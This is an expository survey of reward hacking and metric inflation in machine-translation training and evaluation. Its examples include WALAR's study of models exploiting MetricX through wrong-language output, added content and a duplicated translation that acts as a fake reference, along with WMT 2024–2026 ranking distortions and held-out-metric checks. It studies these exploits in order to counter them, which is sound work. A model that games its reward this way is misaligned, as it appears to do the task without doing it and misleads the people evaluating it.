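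*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) describes a summariser trained by reinforcement learning on ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary. The version trained on ROUGE alone scored highest on the main ROUGE measure, but human raters found its summaries the least readable. A version that combined ROUGE with ordinary training scored lower on that measure but was rated the most readable. Gehrmann describes disfluent text with high scores as a known problem with overlap rewards, and combined training as one of the remedies researchers tried.

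*Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient Optimization of SPIDEr* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) trained an image captioning model on a reward that combined SPICE, which checks whether a caption mentions the right objects and relations, with CIDEr, which measures overlap with reference captions. SPICE largely ignores grammar, and CIDEr helped make up for that. Human raters strongly preferred the resulting captions to those of the same model trained in the ordinary way or on older metrics.

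Gehrmann reports that models exploited their rewards much less as trained metrics replaced overlap metrics. But when Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models to maximise various metrics in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, they found that training with BLEURT could produce "universal translations", sentences that score highly whatever the reference says. A model that has learned such a sentence can output it for any source text. BARTScore, another trained metric, had the same defect. Adding a constraint on individual tokens made training more robust.

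### WALAR: what QE metrics reward

When a model earns a high reward without doing the task, researchers call it reward hacking. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, studied it while building WALAR, a method for training translation models on untranslated text. They wanted to improve translation for languages with few existing translations, so they had no references and needed QE for the reward. They used MetricX, which they put on a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect), and found that models could exploit it in several ways:

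- **Wrong language.** A Korean translation of an English sentence about gymnastics scored −2.36 when the task was to translate it into Chinese. xCOMET gave it 97.90 out of 100.
- **No translation.** An English paraphrase of an English sentence about a doorbell company scored −0.66.
- **Added content.** A Chinese version of the gymnastics sentence added that athletes could focus on training without worrying about safety. It scored −2.05.
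- **A fake reference.** MetricX can also read a reference placed after the translation. A small Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to write every translation twice, so that the second copy acted as a perfectly matching reference. Larger models did not do this.

The researchers then trained LLaMAX, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, on MetricX alone. The share of its output in the wrong language rose from 7.7% to 92.4%.

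#### The composite reward

WALAR adds a language gate and a word-alignment term. An output in the wrong language gets −25, and any other output gets

r = MetricX + 20 × F1

To calculate F1, software pairs words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. Precision (P) is the share of the translation's words that have a partner, recall (R) is the share of the source's words that have one, and F1 is 2PR/(P + R). Added content lowers precision, and omissions lower recall. If nine of the source's ten words have partners, a ten-word translation has an F1 of 0.90. A 15-word translation has an F1 of 0.72, so its reward is 3.6 points lower.

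A system can also exploit the alignment term by copying source words, which align perfectly. WALAR therefore detects passages in another language and masks them before calculating the reward.

The researchers trained LLaMAX with different versions of the reward to see what each part contributed. In the table below, spBLEU is a multilingual form of BLEU, and xCOMET gives its minimum score to outputs in the wrong language. Both scores are for translation from seven languages.

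| Reward | Wrong language | Average length (tokens) | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language gate | 4.0% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| Full WALAR reward | 4.4% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

With only the language gate added, the model's translations were still 27% longer than the human references, which averaged 62 tokens. The researchers attribute the extra length to added content. spBLEU fell below its starting point, but xCOMET rose by five points. A team that relied on xCOMET would have kept this version over the full one, even though xCOMET was not part of the reward.

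Liu and colleagues chose the weight of 20 after testing six values on a validation set. Raising the weight from 0 to 20 increased spBLEU from 12.9 to 19.7, while MetricX and xCOMET both got slightly worse. They relied on spBLEU partly because training could have inflated the other two. That made spBLEU a selection score, but any inflation from choosing among six settings on separate data should be small.

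#### How much of the gain is real

Besides training LLaMAX with GRPO, the researchers fine-tuned a copy on the best of 32 samples for each sentence, as ranked by the WALAR reward. They tested the models on 1,414 language directions:

| Model | spBLEU | xCOMET | MetricX | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMAX | 17.27 | 64.97 | −7.42 | 57.25 |
| Fine-tuned on best-of-32 | 18.82 | 67.27 | −6.70 | – |
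| Trained with WALAR | 19.49 | 71.34 | −5.40 | 67.03 |

The model that supplied the reward also produced the MetricX scores, though for these it had a reference as well. The two-point gain on MetricX therefore includes an unknown amount of inflation. The other columns suggest that this amount is not trivial. Fine-tuning on best-of-32 achieved 70% of WALAR's gain in spBLEU but only 36% of its gain on each of MetricX and xCOMET, so reinforcement learning added much more on the learned metrics than on word overlap. The difference may partly reflect good paraphrasing that spBLEU misses and partly inflation that xCOMET shares with MetricX.

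WALAR's score from Gemini 3 Flash, an LLM judge that was not part of the reward, rose by almost ten points. But the evaluation used the same language-identification software as the reward, and gave the minimum score to any output the software labeled as the wrong language. WALAR reduced the share of such outputs by about three percentage points, which could account for roughly two of the ten points. Those two points reflect a real improvement if the software identifies languages correctly.

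Native speakers also compared WALAR's translations with the original model's in two directions. In Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred WALAR's in 42% of cases and the original model's in 24%. In English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. Liu and colleagues do not state how many sentences the annotators compared. Together with the spBLEU and Gemini results, these preferences are strong evidence that quality improved, but they cannot establish how much of the MetricX gain was real.

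### Other composite rewards

Other teams have combined different metrics, and their choice of reported scores affects how much their results show.

Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, gave equal weight to CometKiwi and LaBSE, a model that measures how close the source and translation are in meaning. The two scores correlated at 0.53 across 5,060 translations, so each added information. The researchers trained two sizes of NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, to translate English into 13 languages.

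The paper reports chrF++, BLEU, COMET-22 and BERTScore, which compares a translation with a reference using a language model's representations of words. None of these is in the reward, though COMET-22 is closely related to CometKiwi. The paper calls COMET-22 fully independent in one place but acknowledges this relationship in another. Its main metric, chrF++, is a better check than COMET-22, and chrF++ scores improved in all 13 languages.

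Annotators also compared 50 pairs of translations in each of four languages. For Traditional Chinese, where chrF++ had risen by 3.9 points, they preferred the trained model's translation in 68% of pairs and the original model's in 8%. For Turkish, Bengali and Polish, where chrF++ had risen by two points or less, they had no significant preference. With only 50 pairs per language, the study could easily have missed a small improvement.

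During a longer training run, the Tibetan model's chrF++ score collapsed to below 2. The outputs in each group had come to receive nearly identical rewards, so dividing by the rewards' standard deviation turned tiny differences into large updates. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues therefore recommend testing saved versions of the model on held-out data during training and keeping the best one.

The GRPO reward that Lin and colleagues used for literary translation was

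r = learned reward + 0.05 × BLEU + format term

The format term penalises output that the software cannot read. The weight of 0.05 looks small, but the learned reward typically ranges from −3 to 3 and BLEU from 0 to 100. A difference of 20 BLEU points is therefore worth a full point of reward. The researchers tried several weights, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge:

| Weight on BLEU | Main score (0–100) | Score without a reference |
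|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.48 | 69.71 |
| 0.01 | 66.10 | 71.86 |
| 0.05 | 67.25 | 73.11 |
| 0.1 | 66.80 | 73.40 |
| BLEU only | 65.49 | 72.75 |

With no weight on BLEU, the model ended below the 65.74 it had scored before reinforcement learning. Giving BLEU some weight clearly helped, but the best weight is less certain, since 0.05 gave the highest main score and 0.1 the highest on the other score. The 67.25 in this table is the paper's headline result, so the team appears to have chosen the weight using the same score it reported. Any resulting inflation is probably small, because the two best settings differ by only 0.45 points.

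All of the paper's quality scores come from LLM judges, with no human ratings. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, had no part in training. Qwen3-235B, whose grades were used to make the training pairs, was one of three additional judges. It ranked the team's larger model above Kimi K2, a much bigger general-purpose model, while both Claude judges ranked Kimi K2 higher. Qwen may have been biased towards a model trained on its own grades. But DeepSeek V3.1, which had no such connection, also ranked the team's model higher, so the evidence for bias is weak.

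*Translation with Thought* (2026) used BLEU for a similar purpose. When rewarded for semantic similarity, the model had learned to write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source. To correct this, the paper combined BLEU with COMET, and both scores then rose together during training. That is limited evidence of quality, since the model was being trained on both.

Selection and reporting overlap most in *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model trained to decide when to look up information before translating. The quality reward was half COMET and half an LLM judge's score, and the paper reports both as results. It also reports an MQM score, but this comes from an LLM judge too, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the default for all the LLM-based evaluations. On a set of knowledge-intensive English–Chinese texts, the system beat the strongest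 supervised baseline on COMET (0.888 against 0.880) and on the judge's score (0.939 against 0.920), but scored lower on BLEU (52.4 against 55.4).

Li and colleagues argue that supervised training brings a model's wording closer to the references, which raises BLEU without necessarily improving quality. This is plausible, but inflated COMET and judge scores would produce the same pattern, and the main results include no human ratings that could settle the question.

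Their central claim, that a model should look things up selectively, has better support. They compared the system with two versions trained on the same quality reward, one that always looked things up and one that never did, so all three had the same opportunity to exploit the reward. The selective version did better on COMET and the judge's score, and also on BLEU, in all five test settings.

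## Ranking systems with a composite score: the WMT evaluations of 2024 to 2026

In a competition that ranks systems by an automatic score, one team's inflated score lowers other teams' ranks. WMT's general translation task provides the best record of this because the organisers publish both an automatic ranking and human ratings for many of the same systems.

Each year the organisers of WMT, a machine translation conference, release new source texts, teams submit translations, and human ratings decide the official result. Those ratings take a long time. In 2025, 36 teams entered, and the organisers added 24 more systems, mostly general-purpose language models. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that English–Japanese annotators spent an average of 89 seconds on each segment, usually about a paragraph, and made 378 annotations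 per system, which comes to more than nine hours per system. Rating the 25 systems that the organisers left out of the human evaluation would have taken about another 234 hours for that language pair, which was one of 16.

The organisers therefore used AutoRank, a composite of automatic metrics, to decide which systems people would rate.

### How AutoRank worked in 2025

AutoRank combined five metrics. Two used GEMBA-ESA, a prompt for grading translations with a large language model and no reference translation. One ran it on GPT-4.1 and the other on Command A. The remaining three were trained metrics. MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL and xCOMET-XL used a human reference translation, while CometKiwi-XL worked without one.

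For each language pair, the organisers calculated the ranking in four steps:

1. Average each metric's scores over the test set, giving one score x per system and metric.
2. Put the metrics on a common scale with z = (x − median) / (highest score − 25th percentile), where the median, highest score and percentile are taken across systems.
3. Average the five values of z with equal weights.
4. Stretch the averages so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets N, the number of systems.

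English–Egyptian Arabic had 37 systems. Their CometKiwi scores had a median of 0.552, a 25th percentile of 0.526 and a maximum of 0.658. Shy-hunyuan-MT had the maximum score, so its z was (0.658 − 0.552)/(0.658 − 0.526) = 0.80. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored exactly the median, so its z was 0. The average z over all five metrics was 0.62 for Shy-hunyuan-MT, 0.32 for Gemini and −1.68 for the worst system. Gemini's AutoRank was therefore 1 + 36 × (0.62 − 0.32)/(0.62 + 1.68), or about 5.7. The published figure is 5.6 because of rounding.

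Using the 25th percentile instead of the lowest score keeps one broken system from setting the scale, but the formula has no similar protection against a suspiciously high score. It does cap the benefit of such a score, because the leading system's z on a metric cannot exceed 1. A system therefore has to do well on several metrics to gain a large lead, and the three trained metrics together carried 60% of the weight.

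The organisers used different metrics for some language pairs. Where no human reference existed, they dropped CometKiwi because MetricX and xCOMET could themselves run as quality estimation (QE) metrics. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody had established that the main metrics were reliable, they used only chrF++.

The organisers then filled about 18 places per language pair. The first eight went to the best "constrained" systems, which have at most 20 billion parameters and openly released weights. The other places went to the best remaining systems. A system that was not selected kept its AutoRank position as its official result, so one team's inflated score could prevent another team's system from being rated by humans.

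The 2024 version used a narrower set of metrics, including COMET, and a different rule for combining them.

### Tower in 2024

*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2024) reports that Unbabel-Tower70B came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs. In the human evaluation it won 8 pairs, more than any other participating team's system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that the organisers added, won 9. A pair can have several winners because systems tie for first place when their human ratings don't clearly differ.

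The organisers think the difference probably arose because Tower had used COMET for MBR decoding and COMET was also part of the automatic ranking. The comparison by Pombal and colleagues supports this explanation, since it found that COMET overstated Tower's lead on that year's English–Chinese data. But Tower was also a very good system, and the inflation mainly raised an already strong result to first place in every language pair.

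### Shy-hunyuan-MT in 2025

The organisers added more kinds of metric to the AutoRank composite in 2025, but one system still came first in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. That system was Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters based on Tencent's Hunyuan.

Human raters preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was in the top group in 14 of the 16 pairs, leaving aside the human reference translations. Shy-hunyuan-MT reached the top group in three: Czech–Ukrainian, English–Italian and English–Korean. The table shows its results in these three pairs and some others. Its AutoRank was 1.0 in all of them. A range of human ranks means that the ratings could not separate it from its neighbours. The human ranks count the reference translation as an entry.

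| English into | Human rank | Human score (0–100) | Best machine system's human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

The organisers suggest that the difference may come from the system's training. Its developers had used reinforcement learning with two reward signals, xCOMET-XXL and a GEMBA judge running on DeepSeek V3. AutoRank contained a smaller xCOMET and two GEMBA judges running on other models. The organisers had included such judges to reduce bias towards reranked output, but the system that came first had been trained with the same kind of judge as part of its reward.

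Even so, much of the system's quality was real, because a model that had only learned to score well on metrics could not have matched its results. It was the best constrained system in 10 language pairs, and for Korean its ratings were indistinguishable from those of Gemini and the human translation.

The individual metrics for English–Czech suggest where the inflation lay:

| System | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX | GEMBA (Command A) | GEMBA (GPT-4.1) | Human |
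|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.639 | −5.5 | 83.7 | 89.4 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.633 | 0.574 | −6.2 | 83.8 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Laniqo | 0.643 | 0.608 | −6.5 | 67.3 | 69.9 | 66.1 |

All three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini. Both LLM judges scored Gemini slightly higher, as people did, although Shy-hunyuan-MT had trained on a judge of the same kind. Running the prompt on a different model from the one used in training may have kept the judges partly independent.

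Laniqo, which used both MBR decoding and QE, is a clearer case. xCOMET rated it above Gemini, but people scored it more than 22 points below Gemini. The LLM judges' scores reflected most of that gap. Averaging the two kinds of metric gave Laniqo an AutoRank of 8.6, level with Command A and just ahead of Claude 4. People scored those two systems 10 and 13 points higher than Laniqo.

AutoRank still gave a reasonably good rough ranking. Across the 19 machine systems that people rated for English–Czech, the rank correlation between AutoRank and the human scores is 0.80. It was less accurate among the top systems for some language pairs. For English–Japanese, AutoRank's top two systems were Shy-hunyuan-MT and In2x, which also used MBR. People scored them 79.9 and 77.8, but gave 84.8 to Mistral Medium, which was only tenth on AutoRank among the systems they rated.

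*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* tested how well metrics could rank the surviving systems' translations of the same text. For each source text, the paper took eight of the WMT25 translations and compared each metric's ranking with the human one using Kendall's τ, which is 100 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. CometKiwi-XL scored 1.6 for Chinese and 4.9 for Russian, and MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL scored 4.9 and 6.3. The best LLM judges, which compared translations in pairs, scored 23.1 and 30.8.

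AutoRank had already removed many of the systems that scored poorly on the trained metrics, and some of the remaining systems had been optimised for such metrics. Both effects weaken the correlation among the remaining translations, so these low figures do not mean that the metrics are useless in general. The figures still matter, because those are the translations that a competition has to rank.

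### English to Egyptian Arabic

Shy-hunyuan-MT's worst mismatch with human judgement among the pairs where it led AutoRank was in Egyptian Arabic. These are the automatic ranks from the preliminary report by Kocmi and colleagues, with the human scores published later:

| System | AutoRank | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Wenyiil | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Algharb | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| GemTrans | 3.4 | 3.7 |
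| CommandA-WMT | 4.0 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.5 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 8.3 | 74.0 |
| IRB-MT | 10.8 | 51.9 |

Across all 18 machine systems that people rated, the rank correlation between AutoRank and the human scores is −0.27. IRB-MT ranked 22nd on AutoRank and reached human evaluation only because some places were reserved for constrained systems, yet people scored it above 12 of the other 17. The official positions of the 19 systems that nobody rated are based on AutoRank alone.

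The cause is very probably dialect. The task was to translate into Egyptian Arabic, but Kocmi and colleagues note that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and official documents. The human scores fit this explanation. Nine machine systems scored 29 or more and nine scored 3.7 or less, with none in between, as expected from a fault that a text either has or lacks. The three annotators also agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.96 on the segments they all rated, compared with 0.28 for Japanese. A score of 3.2 therefore mainly reflects a failure to follow the task, and an Egyptian reader might still understand the translation perfectly well.

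Averaging each metric over two groups of systems shows which metrics missed the fault:

| Metric | Six systems people rated above 50 | Nine systems people rated below 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Human score | 62.7 | 2.4 |
| CometKiwi | 0.546 | 0.634 |
| xCOMET | 0.254 | 0.311 |
| MetricX (closer to 0 is better) | −8.1 | −7.0 |
| GEMBA (Command A) | 75.6 | 71.2 |
| GEMBA (GPT-4.1) | 78.6 | 67.3 |

All three trained metrics scored the nine failing systems higher as a group than the six good ones, and CometKiwi scored every failing system above every good one. The LLM judges, whose prompt named the target language, scored the good group higher but still gave the failing systems about 70 out of 100. Ranking by the two judges alone, with the same scaling, would have put Gemini first, GPT-4.1 second and Shy-hunyuan-MT eighth. GPT-4.1 was one of the two judges, so it scored its own translations, but it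 rated Gemini's slightly higher.

CometKiwi gives low scores to some outputs in the wrong language. When the organisers gave it the English source text in place of a translation, its average score was 0.23, compared with 0.55 for the human references. Standard Arabic is much harder for it to detect, because the text is fluent, has the right meaning and is in a closely related variety. CometKiwi's input also has no label for the variety the task requires.

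#### A blind spot or inflation?

The metrics overrated any system that wrote fluent standard Arabic, even if nobody had optimised it for a metric. The nine failing systems included Aya Expanse 8B and Command R7B, general-purpose models that the organisers had prompted themselves without any selection step. CometKiwi scored both above GPT-4.1, which people rated 77.0.

Optimisation can make a blind spot more harmful, though. If a model can produce both varieties, selecting or training with a metric that scores standard Arabic higher, as CometKiwi does, will favour standard Arabic in the output.

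Comparing the ordinary Command A, which the organisers ran, with CommandA-WMT, which added preference tuning and MBR decoding, gives a rough test of these changes. For English–Czech, the AutoRank improved from 8.6 to 3.5 and the human score rose from 76.4 to 82.6. For Egyptian Arabic, the AutoRank improved from 8.3 to 4.0, but the human score fell from 74.0 to 34.6. Four of the five metrics rose for Egyptian Arabic, and only the GPT-4.1 judge's score fell. The same kind of optimisation appears to have helped in Czech but moved the system towards the wrong dialect in Arabic. The comparison does not separate training from selection, so the tuning data could also have caused the change in dialect.

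Shy-hunyuan-MT's first place probably has more than one cause. The blind spot explains how a system could write in the wrong dialect and still rank near the top, but not why Shy-hunyuan-MT beat the eight other systems with near-zero human scores, which presumably made the same mistake. Its xCOMET score was 0.388, while theirs averaged 0.302. Shy-hunyuan-MT may have written better standard Arabic, or training on xCOMET may have inflated its score. The human ratings were too close to zero for all nine systems to distinguish between these explanations.

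The organisers could have addressed the optimisation problem by ranking with a metric that no entrant had used, but if that metric ignored dialect, it would still have ranked these systems too high. To address the dialect problem, they needed to check the language variety directly or use human evaluators.

### The 2026 rules

In March 2026, Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that automatic metrics would no longer decide which systems got a human evaluation. Under the rules (WMT, 2026), people would rate every team's main entry except obviously broken outliers, though the organisers could also drop the weakest unconstrained systems if far too many teams entered. The organisers would not publish a preliminary automatic ranking.

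To keep the cost down, the organisers planned to have annotators compare several translations at once and to sample systems dynamically. According to a notice from WMT (2026), weaker systems would receive fewer ratings as the evaluation went on. This still saves effort on poor systems, but the organisers now use early human scores to identify them. An unlucky start could leave a good system with few ratings and an uncertain score. However, that error is due to chance, and a team cannot train its system to exploit it as it can with a published metric.

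The conference took place in Budapest in late October. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the findings paper with the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", so the organisers evidently went ahead with both changes.

The new human scores also gave a fresh test of the metrics. *Hy-MT3* reproduces results from the WMT26 metrics task for eight translation directions. One of them, soft pairwise accuracy, measures how closely a metric agrees with people about which of two systems is better and how clear the difference is:

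| Metric | Soft pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 0.920 |
| chrF | 0.890 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B as judge) | 0.884 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.822 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.724 |

The lowest two belong to metric families that were in AutoRank a year earlier, and both did worse than chrF. Entrants optimising for those families would produce this pattern, since few teams now train or select with chrF. The references could also explain it. According to the metrics-task description from WMT (2026), they were machine translations that people had post-edited or that an automatic process had selected and reviewed. Such references may suit an overlap metric like chrF better than independent human translations do, and CometKiwi does not use references.

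An LLM judge can perform worse than chrF, despite the general claim in *Hy-MT3*. When the results also include accuracy on individual segments, the LLM judge gemba-poly averages 0.697 and chrF averages 0.746.

Replacing AutoRank's trained metrics with the best judge of 2026 would have brought back the problem of selecting and scoring translations with closely related models. The UvA-MT team chose its WMT26 translations with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, and the top official entry in the metrics task ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash.

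## Checking the gain with held-out metrics

WMT could replace its automatic ranking with human ratings because it holds only one evaluation a year. A team that changes its system every week cannot have people rate each version, so it needs an automatic check that is not distorted by its own selection. A held-out metric, which is not used in selection or training, can provide this check if its errors differ from those of the selection metric.

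### Reserving the metrics

Before the first tuning run, the team should write down which metrics it is reserving. Tuning includes filtering data, choosing a prompt, setting the pool size and picking a saved version of the model. If the team checks a reserved metric after each change and keeps the changes that improve it, the metric has become a selection score. In practice, the team can reserve two metrics, one to consult during development and one to compute only at the end. A team that starts from someone else's model should also ask which metrics the developers used to tune it.

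The reserved metrics should differ from the selection score in type, base model and training data. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, list these properties for dozens of metrics and measure how well each agreed with people about which translation system was better. They then repeated the measurement without the systems that might have been tuned to a metric, which left mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. Agreement here is soft pairwise accuracy, averaged over 14 language pairs:

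| Metric | Type | Base model | Trained on human scores | All systems | Without tuned systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Overlap | None | No | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of word representations | XLM-RoBERTa | No | 0.770 | 0.764 |
| COMET-22 | Trained | XLM-RoBERTa | Yes | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 with reference | Trained | Gemma 3 | Yes | 0.727 | 0.749 |
| CometKiwi-22 | Trained, no reference | InfoXLM | Yes | 0.526 | 0.551 |
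| GPT-4.1 | Prompted judge, no reference | GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 | 0.840 |

COMET-22's agreement with human judgments improved noticeably when the tuned systems were excluded, while that of chrF, BERTScore and GPT-4.1 barely changed. The largest improvement, from 0.572 to 0.684, was for a deliberately limited metric that scores the translation without using the source or a reference. This metric can measure fluency but not accuracy, so its improvement fits the earlier finding that selecting with a trained metric can make translations more fluent and less accurate.

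A team that selects with COMET could therefore reserve chrF and an LLM judge for checking the gain. The judge is the better guide to a system's average quality. But on individual segments, GPT-4.1 agreed with people less often than chrF did (0.489 against 0.554), a result that Lavie and colleagues call surprising and cannot fully explain. The judge should come from a different model family than the translation system, because judges tend to score their own family's output higher. It should also come from a different family than any judge used in selection.

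A held-out metric also has to work in the language being tested. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) compared four metrics with human rankings. MetricX and COMET agreed best with people, even though neither was fine-tuned on Esperanto. BLEU was close to random for translation from Spanish into Esperanto but moderately accurate from Esperanto into Spanish. Overlap metrics also depend on good references. In Lavie and colleagues' data, chrF's agreement with people was 0.15 lower in language pairs with poor references than in those with good ones, while COMET-22's was only 0.04 lower.

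### Why a different metric may not be independent

Pombal and colleagues calculated how strongly metrics correlate across English–Chinese translations of the same sentence. This is the relevant correlation for best-of-n, which also compares such translations.

| | BLEURT | MetricX | xCOMET | chrF | COMET | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.67 | – | 0.56 |
| CometKiwi | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.56 | – |

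COMET and BLEURT correlate at 0.75, so BLEURT scores will usually rise when a team selects with COMET, whether or not the translations improve. BLEU and chrF correlate at 0.94, so reporting both adds little information.

The table also shows that correlation alone is a poor guide to whether two metrics are independent. COMET correlates more with chrF than with CometKiwi, although the developers fine-tuned CometKiwi-22 and COMET-22 on the same human scores. COMET and chrF both use the reference, which CometKiwi does not. Two metrics can make the same mistake either because they share a reference or because they share training data.

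Correlations also vary by language. Kocmi and colleagues calculated them across all paragraphs and systems in the WMT25 data, so they partly reflect how paragraphs differ in difficulty. For English–German, CometKiwi correlated at 0.79 with xCOMET, 0.61 with MetricX and 0.55 with the GPT-4.1 judge. The two LLM judges correlated at 0.74 with each other, so a second judge is not an independent check on the first either.

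Some mistakes are common to every available metric. *REBEAL* tested whether metrics distinguished a correct reference from one with a wrong name. When the error was small, xCOMET scored the translation higher against the incorrect reference in 38% of segments, MetricX did so in 30%, and chrF almost always did. Averaging xCOMET with its reference-free counterpart left the failure rate unchanged, because the counterpart gives the same score with either reference. Taking the lower of the two scores cut the rate to 21%, but only by ignoring the reference in most segments.

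### Scoring three outputs

For each test sentence, the team should score the greedy output, one random candidate from the pool, and the selected candidate. Suppose the averages come out like this:

| Output | Selection score | Held-out metric |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 80 | 74 |
| Random candidate | 78 | 73 |
| Selected candidate | 85 | 76 |

Selection raised the selection score by 7 points and the held-out score by 3 compared with a random candidate. The gains over the greedy output, which users would otherwise get, were 5 and 2 points, because sampling lowered the two scores by 2 points and 1 point. Including the random candidate separates the effect of selection from this loss.

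Scores for the three outputs are comparable only if they come from the same version of the software. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored one system's English–Chinese translations twice with the same COMET model. An outdated version of the package gave 0.911 and the current one gave 0.862, a larger difference than most published gains.

In the same study, Zouhar and colleagues recommend two checks that need no quality metric. Before calculating any average, they advise setting the score to zero for empty outputs and for those that a language-identification program flags as being in the wrong language. COMET gave empty English–German translations an average of 0.335, when a person would give them zero. In a test that called for Russian, it gave Ukrainian output 0.797, compared with 0.853 for Russian output.

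### Watching the scores as the pool grows

A single pool size gives only one pair of gains, so the team can learn more by repeating the comparison with 1, 2, 4, 8 and more candidates. This needs no extra sampling, because the team can draw the smaller pools at random from the largest one.

The two metrics have different scales, so the team should divide each rise by that metric's standard deviation among candidates for the same sentence. In the normal model, the held-out rise is then a fixed fraction of the selection rise, equal to the correlation between the two metrics, so the two rises form a straight line when plotted against each other. The line is straight even though ordinary inflation is present from the second candidate onwards. It bends if the selection score keeps climbing while the held-out metric levels off or falls. A bend suggests that selection has reached candidates that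 the selection score overrates more than usual, which is a good reason to stop at a smaller pool.

Tan and colleagues, whose study selected translations with CometKiwi, give figures that show how differently held-out metrics can behave. These are for English–Chinese with the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Candidates | xCOMET | MetricX | ReMedy | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.62 | −3.10 | 64.59 | 29.7 |
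| 8 | 77.00 | −2.52 | 66.60 | 30.5 |
| 1,024 | 79.12 | −2.31 | 67.01 | 30.5 |
| Share of the rise reached by 8 | 61% | 73% | 83% | 100% |

ReMedy is a newer trained metric. If the scores followed a normal distribution, choosing from 8 candidates would give 44% of the rise from choosing from 1,024. All four metrics levelled off sooner than this. xCOMET, which comes from the same developers as CometKiwi, kept rising longest, as it did for three of the four model sizes in this comparison. This could be because xCOMET shares errors with CometKiwi, or because it is better at distinguishing between good translations.

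The study does not report the average CometKiwi score at each pool size. Because CometKiwi scores have an upper limit, they may have levelled off early too, in which case the early levelling of the other metrics would not be a warning sign. A team running its own check should therefore plot the selection score as well.

### Comparing sentence by sentence

An average can hide a group of sentences that got worse, so the team should plot each sentence's change in the selection score against its change in the held-out metric, both relative to greedy output. Pombal and colleagues did this with COMET and chrF and fitted a line through the points. Selecting with COMET raised the COMET score even among sentences whose chrF score had not changed. Selecting with BLEURT also raised COMET scores, but by less, which is direct evidence that the bias extends to a related metric.

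The plot needs a baseline because chrF is noisy, and noise alone can produce some shift. Pombal and colleagues used the greedy output of a larger model. If the two metrics disagree much more often after selection than they do on the larger model's output, the team should read the sentences on which they disagree most. Those sentences may also reveal a fault that a simple rule could catch, such as output in the wrong language.

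### Estimating shared error with a few human ratings

A small set of human ratings can show how much of a held-out gain is real. Let S be the selection score, H the held-out metric and Q the true quality, and let each r be a correlation among candidates for the same sentence. Selecting from n candidates raises S by e(n) of its standard deviations. On average, H then rises by r_SH × e(n) of its own standard deviations, and quality by r_SQ × e(n) of its own. A rise of one standard deviation in quality would by itself raise H by r_HQ, so the part of H's rise that comes from quality is r_SQ × r_HQ × e(n). Dividing this by the whole rise gives

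real share of the held-out gain = (r_SQ × r_HQ) / r_SH

The correlation between the two metrics' errors follows from the same three numbers:

shared error = (r_SH − r_SQ × r_HQ) / √[(1 − r_SQ²)(1 − r_HQ²)]

Two metrics that correlate at 0.75, as COMET and BLEURT do, could be in very different positions:

| Each metric's correlation with quality | Correlation between their errors | Real share of the held-out gain |
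|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.80 | 0.31 | 85% |

Accurate metrics correlate with each other because both track quality. Inaccurate ones can correlate just as strongly because they make the same mistakes.

To estimate the correlations with quality, a team could take 100 sentences, draw four random candidates for each, and have two people rate all 400. It should subtract each sentence's average from the scores and ratings before correlating them, so that differences in difficulty between sentences do not affect the result. The candidates must be random because selected candidates all have high selection scores, which hides most of the relationship between score and quality.

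Human ratings are noisy too, which makes both metrics look less accurate than they are. If R is the correlation between the two raters, the corrected formula is

real share = (r_SA × r_HA) / (R × r_SH)

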